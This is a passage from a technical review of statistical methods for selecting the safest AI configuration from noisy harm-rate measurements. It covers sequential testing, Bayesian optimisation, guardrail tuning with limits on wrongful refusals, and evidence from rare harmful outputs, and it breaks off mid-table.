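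LUCB, which Kalyanakrishnan, Tewari, Auer and Stone published in 2012, decides what to run next as well as when to stop. Restated for harm rates, it repeats four steps:

1. For each configuration, calculate a confidence interval for its harm rate that allows for repeated looks.
2. Take the configuration with the lowest observed rate as the leader, and the one among the others whose interval reaches lowest as the challenger.
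3. Stop if the leader's upper limit is below the challenger's lower limit, and choose the leader.
4. Otherwise run both once more and return to the first step.

The original algorithm's intervals, like the guarantee for UCB-E, do not account for low variance. Separating A from B requires an interval of roughly half a percentage point on either side, and the original kind needs about 74,000 runs to become that narrow, even without an allowance for repeated looks. Later versions build their intervals from the function d of the allocation rule, which makes them far narrower at low harm rates.

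In 2016, Aurélien Garivier and Emilie Kaufmann introduced *Track-and-Stop*, which calculates how best to divide the runs among the configurations. After each run, it recalculates the ideal shares as if the observed harm rates were the true ones, then runs the configuration furthest behind its share. Any configuration with fewer than about √t of the t runs so far goes first, so that A isn't abandoned after an unlucky start. After 4,000 runs, each configuration is guaranteed about 60 of them.

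The algorithm stops when the evidence against every rival is strong enough. For the leader b and a rival i, it calculates

N_b × d(p̂_b, x) + N_i × d(p̂_i, x)

where p̂ is an observed harm rate, N is a number of runs and x is the harm rate of the two configurations pooled. The sum measures how surprising the two results would be if both configurations had the same rate. Because it adds the evidence from the two configurations, it separates A from B with about half as many runs as LUCB, which waits until their intervals no longer overlap, if both use the same threshold.

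### The fewest runs any procedure can need

Garivier and Kaufmann also proved a lower bound. It applies to every procedure that keeps the chance of a wrong choice at or below α whatever the true harm rates are. Such a procedure needs, on average, at least

T* × (1 − 2α) × ln((1 − α)/α) runs,

where 1/T* = max over shares w of min over rivals i of [w_b × d(p_b, xᵢ) + wᵢ × d(pᵢ, xᵢ)]

Here p_b is the true harm rate of the best configuration, and xᵢ is the average of p_b and pᵢ, weighted by their shares of the runs. A procedure has to rule out every set of rates under which a different configuration would be safest. For each rival, the hardest set to rule out is the one in which the rival and the best configuration both have rate xᵢ. The bracket is the average evidence that one run provides against that set, and 1/T* is the bracket's value for the rival that is hardest to rule out, when the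 runs are divided as well as possible.

For A and B alone, with rates of 1 and 2 percent, the best division gives A 53 percent of the runs, and each run provides 0.000865 units of evidence. At 5 percent error the procedure requires 0.9 × ln 19 = 2.65 units, or about 3,100 runs in total. In the rare version, with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 percent, the bound is about 31,000 runs.

The earlier figure of about 800 runs each, or 1,600 in total, for a 95 percent chance of picking the better of A and B doesn't contradict this lower bound, because that calculation used the true gap. If the rates were 1 and 1.5 percent, the same 1,600 runs would lead to the wrong choice about 18 percent of the time. The bound applies to procedures that have to work for any gap, and an indifference zone saves runs by removing that requirement. Using shared prompts can also reduce the number of runs below the bound, which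 assumes that the configurations' results are independent.

For all eight configurations the bound is about 3,600 runs, only a sixth more than for A and B alone, and more than four-fifths of those runs go to A and B. That is within the team's budget of 4,000, but no practical algorithm needs so few runs at 5 percent error. Track-and-Stop matches the bound only as the tolerated error shrinks towards zero. If the observed rates matched the true ones, it would need about 21,000 runs with the stopping threshold that Garivier and Kaufmann proved safe for yes-or-no results, and about 7,200 with the lower, unproved threshold that they used in simulations. Without an indifference zone, the team should therefore expect to run out of budget before it reaches 95 percent certainty.

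### Early stopping in language-model evaluations

Four papers from the summer of 2026 apply early stopping to language models, and only one of them is mainly about comparing models.

*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests, for every pair of models on a leaderboard, whether each model beats the other. Each round runs every model on every question, and each comparison has an e-process built from bets on the paired differences in score. The method reports that one model beats another when the e-process for that comparison passes a threshold. The threshold starts high because there are many comparisons, and it falls as evidence accumulates in the other comparisons. The chance of ever reporting a false advantage, over all pairs and all rounds, is at most 5 percent.

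The bets in this method must be proportional to the number of questions in each group. Two models can have the same average score while one does better on algebra and the other on geometry. Betting more on the algebra questions would then accumulate winnings even though neither model is better overall. In the paper's simulations, a method that treated questions as interchangeable made false reports for this reason. A safety team therefore can't concentrate its bets on one kind of attack and then claim a lower harm rate over all kinds.

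With ten models and the 1,319 school mathematics questions of GSM8K, the method settled 41 of the 45 pairs after two rounds. The fastest other method with the same guarantee needed six rounds, or 79,140 answers. The order of three closely matched models was still unresolved after 20 rounds. Nine of the 20 single rounds gave a different ranking from the 20 rounds combined because they ordered these three models differently. The method can also require a minimum advantage, much like an indifference zone. When Gao and colleagues set this minimum to one percentage point, the top model no longer counted as better than the runner-up, which it led by 0.7 points. The guarantee covers only the questions in the benchmark.

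The other three papers estimate the score of one model at a time. *CELEUS* (2026) estimates a model's error rate on a large pool of questions with as few labels as possible. A smaller model predicts the score on every question, and the procedure checks the questions where the prediction seems least reliable. To correct for this uneven selection, it gives more weight to questions that had a low chance of being picked. It feeds the corrected estimates into a betting confidence sequence and stops testing when the interval is 5 percentage points wide.

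On three benchmarks, *CELEUS* needed 54 to 62 percent fewer labels than a plain e-process with random sampling. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the number fell from 8,144 to 3,242. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, uses the same results both to group the questions and to calculate the interval. In a simulation designed to reveal the effect of this reuse, its nominal 95 percent intervals missed the true value 16.1 percent of the time, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the e-process methods. *CELEUS* saves only labels, because the model must still answer every question in the pool, so it suits teams whose runs are cheap and whose expert reviews are expensive. An interval 5 points wide is also far too wide to distinguish A from B.

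Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used older models' results to predict which questions would be most informative, and compared several ways of choosing questions in simulated benchmarks of 500. No rule was best throughout. Choosing at random was often competitive, and it did well when the model answered nearly every question correctly, as is usual in a safety test. A rule that rarely picks some questions has to give them a very large weight when it does pick them. The bettor must then keep her stakes small so that one surprising answer can't bankrupt her, and small stakes slow the test.

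Pilditch (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, describes a Bayesian stopping tool in *Knowing When to Stop*. The tool combines the results for all prompts in one statistical model and stops testing when the 97 percent credible interval is narrower than 5 percentage points. Given the prior and the data, the rate being estimated has a 97 percent probability of lying in this interval. Testing can also end earlier if the interval stops shrinking. Pilditch completed nine evaluations of about 2,000 runs each and then calculated where the tool would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved 57 to 97 percent of the runs, and the estimates differed from the full results by 0.6 points on average.

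These savings come from a modest precision target. A and B would each have an interval about 5 points wide within 150 runs, long before the team could tell them apart. When the estimated rate is below 1 percent, the tool multiplies the interval's width by five as a safeguard before comparing it with the target. The lowest rate in the nine evaluations was about 5 percent, so they never triggered this safeguard, and Pilditch tested it separately.

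Zhou, Vossler and colleagues study a case these methods don't cover, in which a tester looks for weak spots by choosing each prompt after seeing the last answer. Because the average over such prompts doesn't estimate a harm rate, they test whether the system meets a minimum standard in every sizeable group of inputs. Their e-processes sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. Failing this test disproves the claim that the system is robust, but passing shows only that this tester's strategy found no weakness, unless the strategy is good enough to find any weakness that exists.

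### Whether Bayesian results depend on the stopping rule

Pilditch uses the stopping rule principle to justify checking the credible interval repeatedly. A Bayesian posterior, here the probability distribution for the harm rate given the data, depends only on the prior and the likelihood of the results, not on why the team stopped. If A and B have produced 10 and 20 harmful outputs in 1,000 runs each, the posterior is the same whether the team planned 1,000 runs or stopped there because it liked the result. The principle requires a prior fixed before the data are seen. Pilditch notes that the tool's model for a whole set of prompts meets this condition, but its model for a single prompt adjusts the prior based on the results. He defends this by arguing that the prior's influence soon fades.

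Patra and Jha accept that the posterior does not depend on the stopping rule, but they object that a decision based on it can still have a high false-positive rate. They cite work by de Heide and Grünwald and by Hendriksen and colleagues on Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the data. A Bayes factor keeps its error rate under repeated checking if the null hypothesis is a single exact value and the prior does not depend on the sample size. For broader null hypotheses, it keeps its error rate only with special priors, and some common default priors fail.

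The two sides average over different things. Suppose the team stops when the posterior probability that one configuration is safer reaches 95 percent. Over many pairs of configurations whose rates vary as the prior assumes, the team will be right at least 95 percent of the time. But it may be right less often over many repetitions with one particular pair. If B's rate is 1.01 percent and A's is 1 percent, the team will often stop on an early fluctuation and pick B, the less safe configuration, nearly half the time.

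This mistake hardly matters for the choice, because the simple regret is a hundredth of a percentage point, but it would matter if the team published the claim that B is safer than A. A team that has to defend that claim should use an e-process. The e-process can be Bayesian, since the combined bet on paired prompts is exactly the Bayes factor that tests equal harm rates against a uniform prior on the share of discordant prompts on which B did worse. A team that only has to choose can use the posterior if its prior gives realistic weight to small gaps and low harm rates. It can also weigh the cost of another run against the expected improvement in the choice, as the Gittins stopping rule does in Bayesian optimisation.

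## Bayesian optimisation over large sets of configurations

Eight configurations are few enough to test each one many times, but a team that tunes several settings at once usually has far more. Two models, four safety instructions that can each be on or off, ten filter thresholds and five temperatures (which control how random a model's text is) make 1,600 configurations, so 4,000 runs would allow only two or three per configuration. Even with 48 configurations, sequential halving would test each one only about 14 times in its first round. A configuration with a harm rate of 5 percent has about an even chance of producing no harmful output in 14 runs.

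Most of the procedures so far also treat configurations as unrelated, so that a run of one says nothing about the others. But two configurations that share a model and a filter and differ in one instruction probably have similar harm rates. Bayesian optimisation uses such similarities to predict the harm rates of configurations that nobody has tested. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, describes the method as a loop, which looks like this for harm rates:

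1. Test a small initial set of configurations, spread across the settings.
2. Fit a *surrogate model*, a cheap statistical model that predicts the harm rate of every configuration and gives the uncertainty of each prediction.
3. Use an *acquisition rule* to score how useful a test of each configuration would be, and pick the one with the highest score, or a batch of them.
4. Run the chosen configurations and add the results to the data.
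5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out, then choose the tested configuration with the lowest predicted harm rate.

According to Frazier, Bayesian optimisation is usually used to tune no more than about 20 settings, with at most a few hundred evaluations. Here, an evaluation is a whole test of one configuration, which may take dozens of runs.

### Predicting untested configurations

The most common surrogate is a *Gaussian process*. Before any test, it treats the unknown harm rates of all configurations as draws from one joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel sets the covariance between any two configurations x and x′. A common choice is

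α₀ × exp(−Σ αᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)²)

where xᵢ is the value of setting i, α₀ is the prior variance of a harm rate, and αᵢ controls how fast the similarity fades as setting i changes. For an on/off setting, the difference is simply 0 or 1. The software usually estimates these constants from the results.

Suppose the prior for every configuration has a mean harm rate of 4 percent and a standard deviation of 3 points, and two configurations that differ only in their filter threshold have a correlation of 0.8. The team runs one of them 100 times and gets 8 harmful outputs. The surrogate gives this result a weight of 0.70 against the prior and predicts a rate of 6.8 percent. For the untested configuration, the prediction rises from 4 to 6.2 percent and the standard deviation falls from 3 to 2.2 points. The 100 runs reduce the uncertainty about the untested configuration as much as about 35 runs of that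 configuration would.

This gain depends on the kernel. If two safety instructions interfere with each other, or the harm rate jumps at a certain temperature, the surrogate will make confident but wrong predictions. Prompts are also difficult because texts have no natural distance between them. MIPRO, the method in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (2024), has a language model write a fixed list of candidate instructions and sets of examples. A Bayesian surrogate then learns which combinations score well, so the search only has to choose from lists.

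Another popular surrogate is the *tree-structured Parzen estimator*, which models the settings that good and bad results tend to have. As *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (Watanabe, 2023) explains, the algorithm starts with random configurations and puts the best few into a "better" group. It fits one probability distribution to the settings of that group and another to the settings of the rest. It then draws candidates from the first distribution and tests the one whose density under the first is highest relative to the second. Watanabe notes that this amounts to picking the configuration most likely to beat a cut-off, which keeps the search close to what has already worked.

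One of the two original versions puts the best 15 percent of the results into the better group, and the other puts in 0.25 times the square root of the number of results. After 23 trials, rounded up, that gives four configurations in the first version and two in the second. The algorithm sorts by observed result, even if the result comes from only a few runs, so a configuration with a lucky test can enter this small group and draw later trials towards its settings.

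### Choosing what to run next

The best-known acquisition rule is *expected improvement*. If f* is the lowest harm rate found so far, and the surrogate predicts a rate with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

expected improvement = σ × [zΦ(z) + φ(z)], where z = (f* − μ)/σ

Here φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Suppose f* is 2 percent. A configuration with a predicted rate of 3 percent and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points has an expected improvement of 0.40 points. One with a predicted rate of 2.2 percent and a standard deviation of 0.3 points has an expected improvement of 0.05 points. The rule tests the first configuration, despite its higher predicted rate, because its true rate could be much lower.

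When results are noisy, f*, the lowest true harm rate among the configurations tested so far, is unknown. Using the lowest observed rate in its place fails if one configuration produces no harmful output in its first 20 runs, because no harm rate can be lower than zero. A common fix is to use the surrogate's lowest predicted mean instead. Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments*, found that this often makes the search cluster around a few candidates and explore too little.

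Letham and colleagues' own rule, *noisy expected improvement*, draws a plausible set of true rates for all the tested configurations from the surrogate, takes the lowest as f*, and calculates the expected improvement. It then averages the results over many such draws. A lucky result with no failures therefore affects f* only as far as the surrogate supports it. The same averaging can cover tests that are still in progress, so a team can run several configurations at once. Letham and colleagues had used the method for dozens of live experiments at Facebook.

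Barker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Faster, Cheaper, Better*, applied a rule of this family to systems that answer questions from documents. They searched over the language model, its temperature and the way the system retrieves text to improve cost, speed, helpfulness and "safety" together, where safety means that the documents support the answer. Each search tried 50 configurations, the first 20 spread evenly across the search space. The noise-aware rule did better than its noiseless version, and both clearly beat random search. The best configuration for financial questions was not the best for medical ones, so the winner of one search may not be the best choice for another product.

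The *knowledge gradient* is the amount by which a test is expected to lower the predicted harm rate of whichever configuration the team would choose afterwards. It can therefore assign value to a test of the current leader, or to a test that mostly gives information about other configurations. Frazier, Powell and Dayanik developed it in 2008 for ranking and selection, with a separate prediction for each option, and extended it to related options a year later.

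The knowledge gradient rule looks only one step ahead, which can be too few when harm rates are low. Suppose A has 5 harmful outputs in 500 runs and B has 10, and the team chooses the configuration with the lower observed rate. One more run of either can't change the choice, so the knowledge gradient is zero for both. Even after 100 more harmless runs, B's rate would be 1.7 percent, still above A's 1 percent. The rule therefore gives testing B little or no value unless it considers large batches of runs. *The Parallel Knowledge Gradient Method for Batch Bayesian Optimization* (2016) presents a method that chooses a batch of configurations together. Its advantage over earlier batch methods was largest when results were noisy.

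A team may also want to know which settings are acceptable, not just which is best. In *Embracing Ambiguity*, Long (2026) proposes a rule that divides the uncertainty of each prediction by how far the prediction is from a risk threshold, so the runs go to settings near the threshold that could fall on either side. The output is a region of settings whose risk is within a tolerance of the lowest. As with Gupta's set of survivors, the team can choose among them by cost or speed.

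### Binomial noise and small first tests

Standard Bayesian optimisation assumes normal noise with the same variance everywhere, but the variance of a measured harm rate rises with the rate. The simplest fix is to give the surrogate a separate noise variance for each result, as Letham and colleagues do. Adding half a harmful output to each count, as in the allocation rule, keeps the estimated variance above zero when an evaluation finds no harmful outputs.

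Matyushin, Zaytsev and colleagues (2019), in *Multifidelity Bayesian Optimization for Binomial Output*, built the binomial distribution into the surrogate instead. The calculation then has no exact solution, so they approximated it. In tests on four artificial functions, the binomial version did better on the two they describe as having a single best point, and the ordinary version did better on the two with many local optima.

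They also used small samples as *low-fidelity* tests, which take fewer runs than the full test but are less precise. After a small test with h harmful outputs in n runs, they model the configuration's harm rate with the distribution Beta(1 + h, 1 + n − h). If the probability that this rate is below the lowest one observed so far exceeds a threshold, they run the full test. Otherwise, they move on to another configuration.

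Their thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 would be too strict for a safety team. Suppose the best observed rate is 2 percent and the small test has 50 runs. If a configuration produces no harmful outputs, the probability that its true rate is below 2 percent is 64 percent, and the test continues. With one harmful output, the probability falls to 27 percent, and the search abandons the configuration. Configuration A, with a true rate of 1 percent, would be abandoned about 40 percent of the time. With a threshold of 0.05, the search would abandon a configuration only after three harmful outputs. A produces that many 1.4 percent of the time, and H nearly 90 percent of the time. The reference value also matters, because a best observed rate of zero would stop every later test at the first stage. In the artificial tests, the two-stage version was only slightly better than testing every configuration in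 full.

Hennig, Brandt and colleagues (2026) combine successive halving with a prior for each configuration, for example from earlier tasks, in *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization*. The search stops early once the prior and the results together are convincing, and choices within a set tolerance of the best count as correct. On records of neural-network training, good priors cut the budget by up to 80 percent. In their theory, a misleading prior cannot make the result worse than using no prior. The theory assumes that the noise stays the same as the tests get longer, which suits tests lengthened by extra rounds of training. But they warn that using less data changes the noise, and a short harm test uses less data.

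### A limit on wrongful refusals

A configuration that refuses every request has a harm rate of zero. A search that only minimises harm will therefore drift towards strict filters and prompts that encourage refusal, and a large search space contains many of these. The usual solution is to add a constraint, for example by minimising the harm rate only among configurations that wrongly refuse no more than 5 percent of harmless requests.

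Bayesian optimisation handles a limit on the wrongful-refusal rate with another surrogate, which predicts that rate. The acquisition rule multiplies the expected improvement by the probability that the configuration meets the limit. A candidate with an expected improvement of 0.4 points and a 30 percent chance of meeting the limit scores 0.12. One with 0.2 points and a 90 percent chance scores 0.18, so the search tests it first.

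Noise makes it uncertain which of the tested configurations meet the limit. Letham and colleagues handle this the same way as the unknown f*. They draw plausible refusal rates along with the harm rates and average over the draws. At the end, the team can choose the configuration with the lowest predicted harm rate among those that meet the limit with, say, 95 percent probability. The multiplication assumes that errors in the two predictions are independent. That is doubtful here, because a filter that blocks more than the surrogate predicted will both lower the harm rate and raise refusals. Letham and colleagues wrote that nobody had extended the knowledge gradient to constraints, but *A New Knowledge Gradient-based Method for Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2021) has since done so.

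The team can also swap the two goals. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, study a language model that blocks or allows each request according to its system prompt. They look for the prompt that lets through the most harmless requests while missing no more than a share α of attacks. Their simpler method, CPS, works in four steps:

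1. Generate N candidate prompts with an automatic prompt writer, using training data only.
2. Run each candidate on separate attacks and calculate a Clopper-Pearson upper limit for its miss rate, with an error allowance of δ/N.
3. Keep the candidates whose upper limit is at most α.
4. Choose the one that lets through the most harmless requests, or none if no candidate is left.

Dividing the allowance by N keeps the chance of certifying any unsafe prompt below δ, and the number of attacks needed grows slowly with N. With α and δ both at 5 percent, a prompt that misses no attack needs 59 attacks to pass if it is the only candidate, 134 if there are 48 candidates, and 194 if there are 1,000. Lowering the limit α has a much larger effect. At α = 1 percent, 48 candidates would need 684 attacks each.

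CPS can't help if none of its candidates is good enough. CRISP, another method by the same researchers, uses the test results to write better prompts, which risks tailoring the prompts to the test data. To limit this risk, it compares each new prompt's upper limits from the training and held-out attacks. If the training limit is more cautious, CRISP releases only that limit. Otherwise it releases a rounded version of the held-out result, which uses up part of a finite allowance, and the search ends when the allowance runs out. On four datasets, the chosen prompts stayed within the permitted miss rate on new test data.

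*MAS-Guard* (2026) uses a looser form of the same idea. A language-model agent rewrites guardrail prompts to raise their average accuracy on harmful and harmless cases, with false alarms capped at 1 percent. The agent can't modify the scoring code, and its development data are separate from the final benchmarks.

### A search over 48 guardrail configurations

Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, applied an off-the-shelf search to whole safety configurations around an unchanged Mistral-7B-Instruct model. Four safety instructions could each be on or off, two against jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model break its rules) and two against malware requests. The output filter, a classifier that estimates the probability of harm, could be absent, "mild" or "strict". This gave 16 × 3 = 48 configurations.

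Abdulkadir first ran the full grid, testing each configuration on 50 malware prompts, 50 jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless prompts, or 7,200 prompts in total. The tuning program Optuna then searched the same space in 24 trials of 10 prompts per dataset, or 720 prompts. It minimised a score that gave a weight of 0.4 to each of the two attack success rates and 0.1 each to harmful answers on harmless prompts and to response time. Abdulkadir then reran the best five configurations on all 150 prompts, which used another 750 prompts.

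The paper reports that the search matched the best grid configurations with about a tenth of the evaluations and an eighth of the time. The tenfold saving excludes the re-scoring, which brings the total to 1,470 prompts, about a fifth of the number used for the grid.

Most of the differences the search had to find are smaller than the noise. Malware success rates in the grid ran from 38 to 60 percent. Near the middle of that range, the standard error is 7 points with 50 prompts and 16 points with 10. By the sample-size formula, comparing two configurations on 50 separate prompts each can reliably detect only differences of at least 28 points, which is more than the whole range in the grid. With 10 prompts each, the threshold is over 60 points. Using the same prompts for every configuration helps, but it doesn't remove the randomness in the model's answers.

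The paper says that adding the strict filter to the bare model cut malware success by 10 points, from 48 to 38 percent. That is five prompts out of 50. Averaged over all the combinations of instructions in the published grid, the strict filter's advantage is about 3 points:

| Filter mode | Blocks answers scored at least | Malware success | Jailbreak success | Harmless prompts with a flagged answer |
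|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% | 98% | 39% |
| Strict | 0.8 | 47% | 92% | 28% |
| Mild | 0.5 | 44% | 90% | 23% |

The names of the modes are reversed, because the mild mode blocks more than the strict mode. The mild mode replaces an answer with a refusal if the classifier puts the probability of harm at 0.5 or more, while the strict mode does so only at 0.8 or more. The mild mode has the lowest average in every column. With response time excluded, all 16 configurations with the mild filter have a better weighted score than any configuration without a filter.

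So the filter mode has a visible effect, but the effects of the instructions are mostly too small to distinguish from the noise. The search could succeed by finding the mild filter, which a third of the configurations have. Abdulkadir did not compare the method with random search, which would have been hard to beat in so small a space. A random half of the 48 configurations contains at least one of the best five 97 percent of the time.

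The same classifier filtered the answers and scored them for harm, a problem that Abdulkadir acknowledges. Any harmful answer that it fails to recognise passes the filter and then counts as harmless. It may also have counted refusals as harmful, because it rates the prompt and the answer together. The paper does not give the cut-off for counting an exchange as harmful. If the cut-off was 0.5, the mild filter had already replaced every answer that could count as harmful with a stock refusal. The 90 percent of jailbreaks that "succeeded" against this filter would then all be stock refusals that the classifier flagged because of the prompts.

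The score also had no term for wrongful refusals. The paper uses flagged answers to harmless prompts as a proxy for over-refusal, but a filter lowers that number by refusing more, so a configuration that refused every harmless request might look excellent. Abdulkadir suggests that a real deployment treat safety and helpfulness as separate goals or as constraints.

### A cost-aware rule for separate configurations

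A surrogate that links configurations is not always worth having. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (Xie, He and Cao, 2026) introduces GittinsEval, which keeps a separate normal distribution for each configuration's score and updates it after every batch of runs. A configuration's *Gittins index* is the guaranteed score an alternative would need to offer before testing the configuration was no longer worth the cost. The index is high when a configuration looks good, when its score is still uncertain, or when its runs are cheap.

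The method gives each configuration an index, which is its predicted score minus a correction. The correction comes from a table calculated in advance, so the method needs little computation. It runs the next batch on the configuration with the highest index, and testing can stop when that configuration has already answered the whole benchmark. Xie and colleagues prove that this rule gives the best balance of score and cost if the normal model holds and the team may recommend only fully tested configurations.

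A team will often want an answer before the search ends, so the recommendation at any moment is the configuration with the highest predicted score minus one standard deviation. This makes configurations with few runs less likely to be recommended. In one experiment on school mathematics questions, the rule reduced the number of changes in the recommendation from 139 to 38.

Xie and colleagues replayed existing results for 103 to 152 candidates on three benchmarks and for 1,500 candidates on each of 57 exam subjects. GittinsEval often reached almost zero simple regret at 1 to 2 percent of the cost of running everything, and its stopping rule usually took effect at 1 to 10 percent. Its lead over Bayesian optimisation was clearest with few candidates and many questions. One Bayesian optimisation method tests each chosen configuration on the full benchmark, so with 122 candidates, 1 percent of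 the full cost covers only one configuration, while GittinsEval can spread the same runs over all 122. The Bayesian optimisation methods sometimes did better on exam subjects with few questions and 1,500 candidates.

These benchmarks measure ability or, in one case, an automatic judge's preferences between answers, not harm. GittinsEval's default settings would suit a safety team badly. They assume the worst-case variance of 0.25 per run, but A's is 0.01. After 500 runs of A, GittinsEval would estimate the standard deviation of the harm rate at 2.2 points, five times the true standard error. Its general prior, centred on a score of 50 percent, is also far from all eight configurations. A team could replace both the variance and the prior with values from earlier safety tests.

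The cost assigned to each run needs the largest change. When all runs cost the same, the default is 0.0001 per run on a score scale from 0 to 1. At the default, a hundred runs cost as much as a harm rate one percentage point higher, which is the whole gap between A and B, so the rule would stop testing long before it could separate them. If the team instead expects a million conversations, values each avoided harmful output at $10 and pays 82 cents per run, a run costs the equivalent of a difference in harm rate of about 0.00000008. That is less than a thousandth of the default, and the rule would keep testing far longer than it did on the ability benchmarks.

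## Selection when harmful outputs are very rare

In the rare version of the example, with 500 runs each, A produces 0.5 harmful outputs on average and B produces 1. A has the lower count 47 percent of the time, B has it 18 percent of the time, and they tie the other 35 percent of the time. If the team breaks ties at random, it picks B about 36 percent of the time.

### Ties and clean sheets

At least one of the eight configurations has no recorded harmful outputs in about 86 percent of repetitions, and two or more have none in 47 percent. If these configurations were evaluated on the same number of outputs, a rule that uses only the counts has to choose between them at random. The average simple regret is about 0.13 percentage points, almost the same as in the original version. But A's harm rate is now only 0.1 percent, so the average harm rate of the deployed configuration is more than twice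 the lowest available.

Counts of rare events follow a Poisson distribution almost exactly, and this distribution depends only on the number of runs multiplied by the harm rate. The earlier results therefore all apply to the rare version if the team has ten times as many runs. Equal allocation would find A nine times in ten with 40,000 runs, costing about $33,000 at 82 cents each. If the harm rates were ten times lower again, the team would need 400,000 runs.

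Adaptive allocation has the same problem. Sequential halving would also need 40,000 runs to do as well as it did in the original version. With 4,000 runs, an average of about four of the eight configurations have no harmful outputs after the first round, and H is one of them 19 percent of the time. Even if the team knew that only A and B were worth testing and gave each 2,000 runs, it would pick A only about 79 percent of the time. For procedures that guarantee 95 percent confidence whatever the true rates are, the lower bound rises from about 3,600 runs to about 36,000.

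Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja (2023), in *Best Arm Identification in Rare Events*, studied this problem for online advertising, where perhaps one viewer in a thousand clicks and few of those buy. They proved that the number of samples needed grows in inverse proportion to the probability of the rarest reward. In their simulations, with a tolerated error of 1 percent and reward probabilities of around one in a thousand, Track-and-Stop took about 930,000 samples to choose among three advertisements and 2 million to choose among five. Their version, which uses the Poisson approximation to calculate how to divide the samples, computed 6 to 12 times faster but needed 1 to 13 percent more samples, so it would not save a safety team any runs.

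In their setting, rarer rewards are also larger, much as a team might count one rare but severe harm as equal to many mild ones. The arm with the rarest rewards takes most of the samples. Apart from the two best arms, an arm that gives rewards ten times as often as the rarest one needs only about a tenth as many samples. A team that weights harms by severity should therefore expect to use most of its samples on configurations whose harms are rare and severe.

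### How much a clean sheet proves

A configuration with harm rate p causes no harm in n independent runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After n clean runs, the team can say with 95 percent confidence that the harm rate is below 3/n. This is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand described in 1983.

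After 500 clean runs, the upper limit on the harm rate is 0.6 percent. (The earlier limit of 0.74 percent came from a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5 percent chance of error on each side.) This rules out the harm rates of G and H but not those of A to E. To show that a configuration is safer than B, the team would need about 1,500 clean runs, and A would have only a 22 percent chance of completing that many without harm.

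The rule of three sets an upper limit. Kaur asks how much a clean sheet should change an evaluator's mind about whether the harm rate is p or some lower, acceptable rate rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of a clean sheet at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower one:

[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ

A ratio near 1 is weak evidence because the result is almost equally likely at either rate. For 500 runs with no harmful outputs, the ratio of the result's probability at B's rate of 0.2 percent to its probability at A's rate of 0.1 percent is 0.61. If the team thought both rates equally likely beforehand, this result raises the probability of the lower rate from 50 to 62 percent.

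The table gives Kaur's figures for the number of clean runs needed to reach various standards when r is one half. The last three columns are for shifting the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of 2, 10 or 100.

| Higher rate, p | 95% upper limit at p | Odds shift by 2 | Odds shift by 10 | Odds shift by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
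| 0.01% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. If deploying an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the safe and unsafe rates of harmful output seem equally likely beforehand, the evaluator needs evidence that shifts the odds a hundredfold toward the safe rate.

Kaur's two theorems follow from this calculation. Suppose the evaluator can afford at most N runs and wants a clean sheet to shift the odds by a factor of s. The boundary harm rate is about

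ln(s)/(N(1 − r))

A feasible number of runs with no harmful outputs is enough to meet the standard for harm rates above the boundary but not below it, however varied the prompts. With 100,000 runs, a twofold shift and r of one half, the boundary is 0.0014 percent, or about one harmful output in 72,000 runs. With the team's 500 runs per configuration, it is 0.28 percent, which is higher than the harm rates of both A and B.

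Seeing one harmful output can be stronger evidence about a configuration's safety than seeing none. With 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, and possible rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent, seeing none shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of 1.3, while seeing one shifts them towards the higher rate by a factor of 1.54. If the lower rate is always half the higher, the two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13 percent, and one harmful output is stronger evidence below that. When the higher rate is 1 percent, one harmful output even favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce about five on average.

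Both theorems assume that the runs are roughly independent. At any given harm rate, clustered prompts make it more likely that a configuration produces no harmful outputs in testing, so the true boundary is higher than the formula gives. When a human tester adapts each question to the last answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred questions. Kaur leaves open whether adaptive testing could need fewer runs than the theorems imply.

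### Harder prompts and when their ranking carries over

The counts depend on the number of runs multiplied by the harm rate, so raising the harm rate helps as much as adding runs in the same proportion. If a set of attack prompts made every configuration fail ten times as often, the harm rates in the rare version would match those in the original, and 4,000 runs would be enough to select A 90 percent of the time.

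An attack is informative only if it succeeds much more often against unsafe systems than safe ones. In Kaur's illustration, one campaign elicits harm from 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. A single failed run of this campaign gives as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1 percent. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85 percent of safe models, five failed runs together would give less evidence than that single run. The evaluator therefore needs to measure the attack against a model known to be unsafe and also estimate how often it succeeds against an acceptable one.

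A ranking on hard prompts carries over to ordinary use if the configurations that fail more on hard prompts also fail more on ordinary ones. This is plausible when the candidates differ in one respect, such as how strict the same filter is. The ranking can reverse when the configurations fail for different reasons. Suppose 1 percent of real traffic consists of attacks, and A and B have these harm rates:

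| Configuration | Attack prompts (1% of traffic) | Other prompts (99% of traffic) | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
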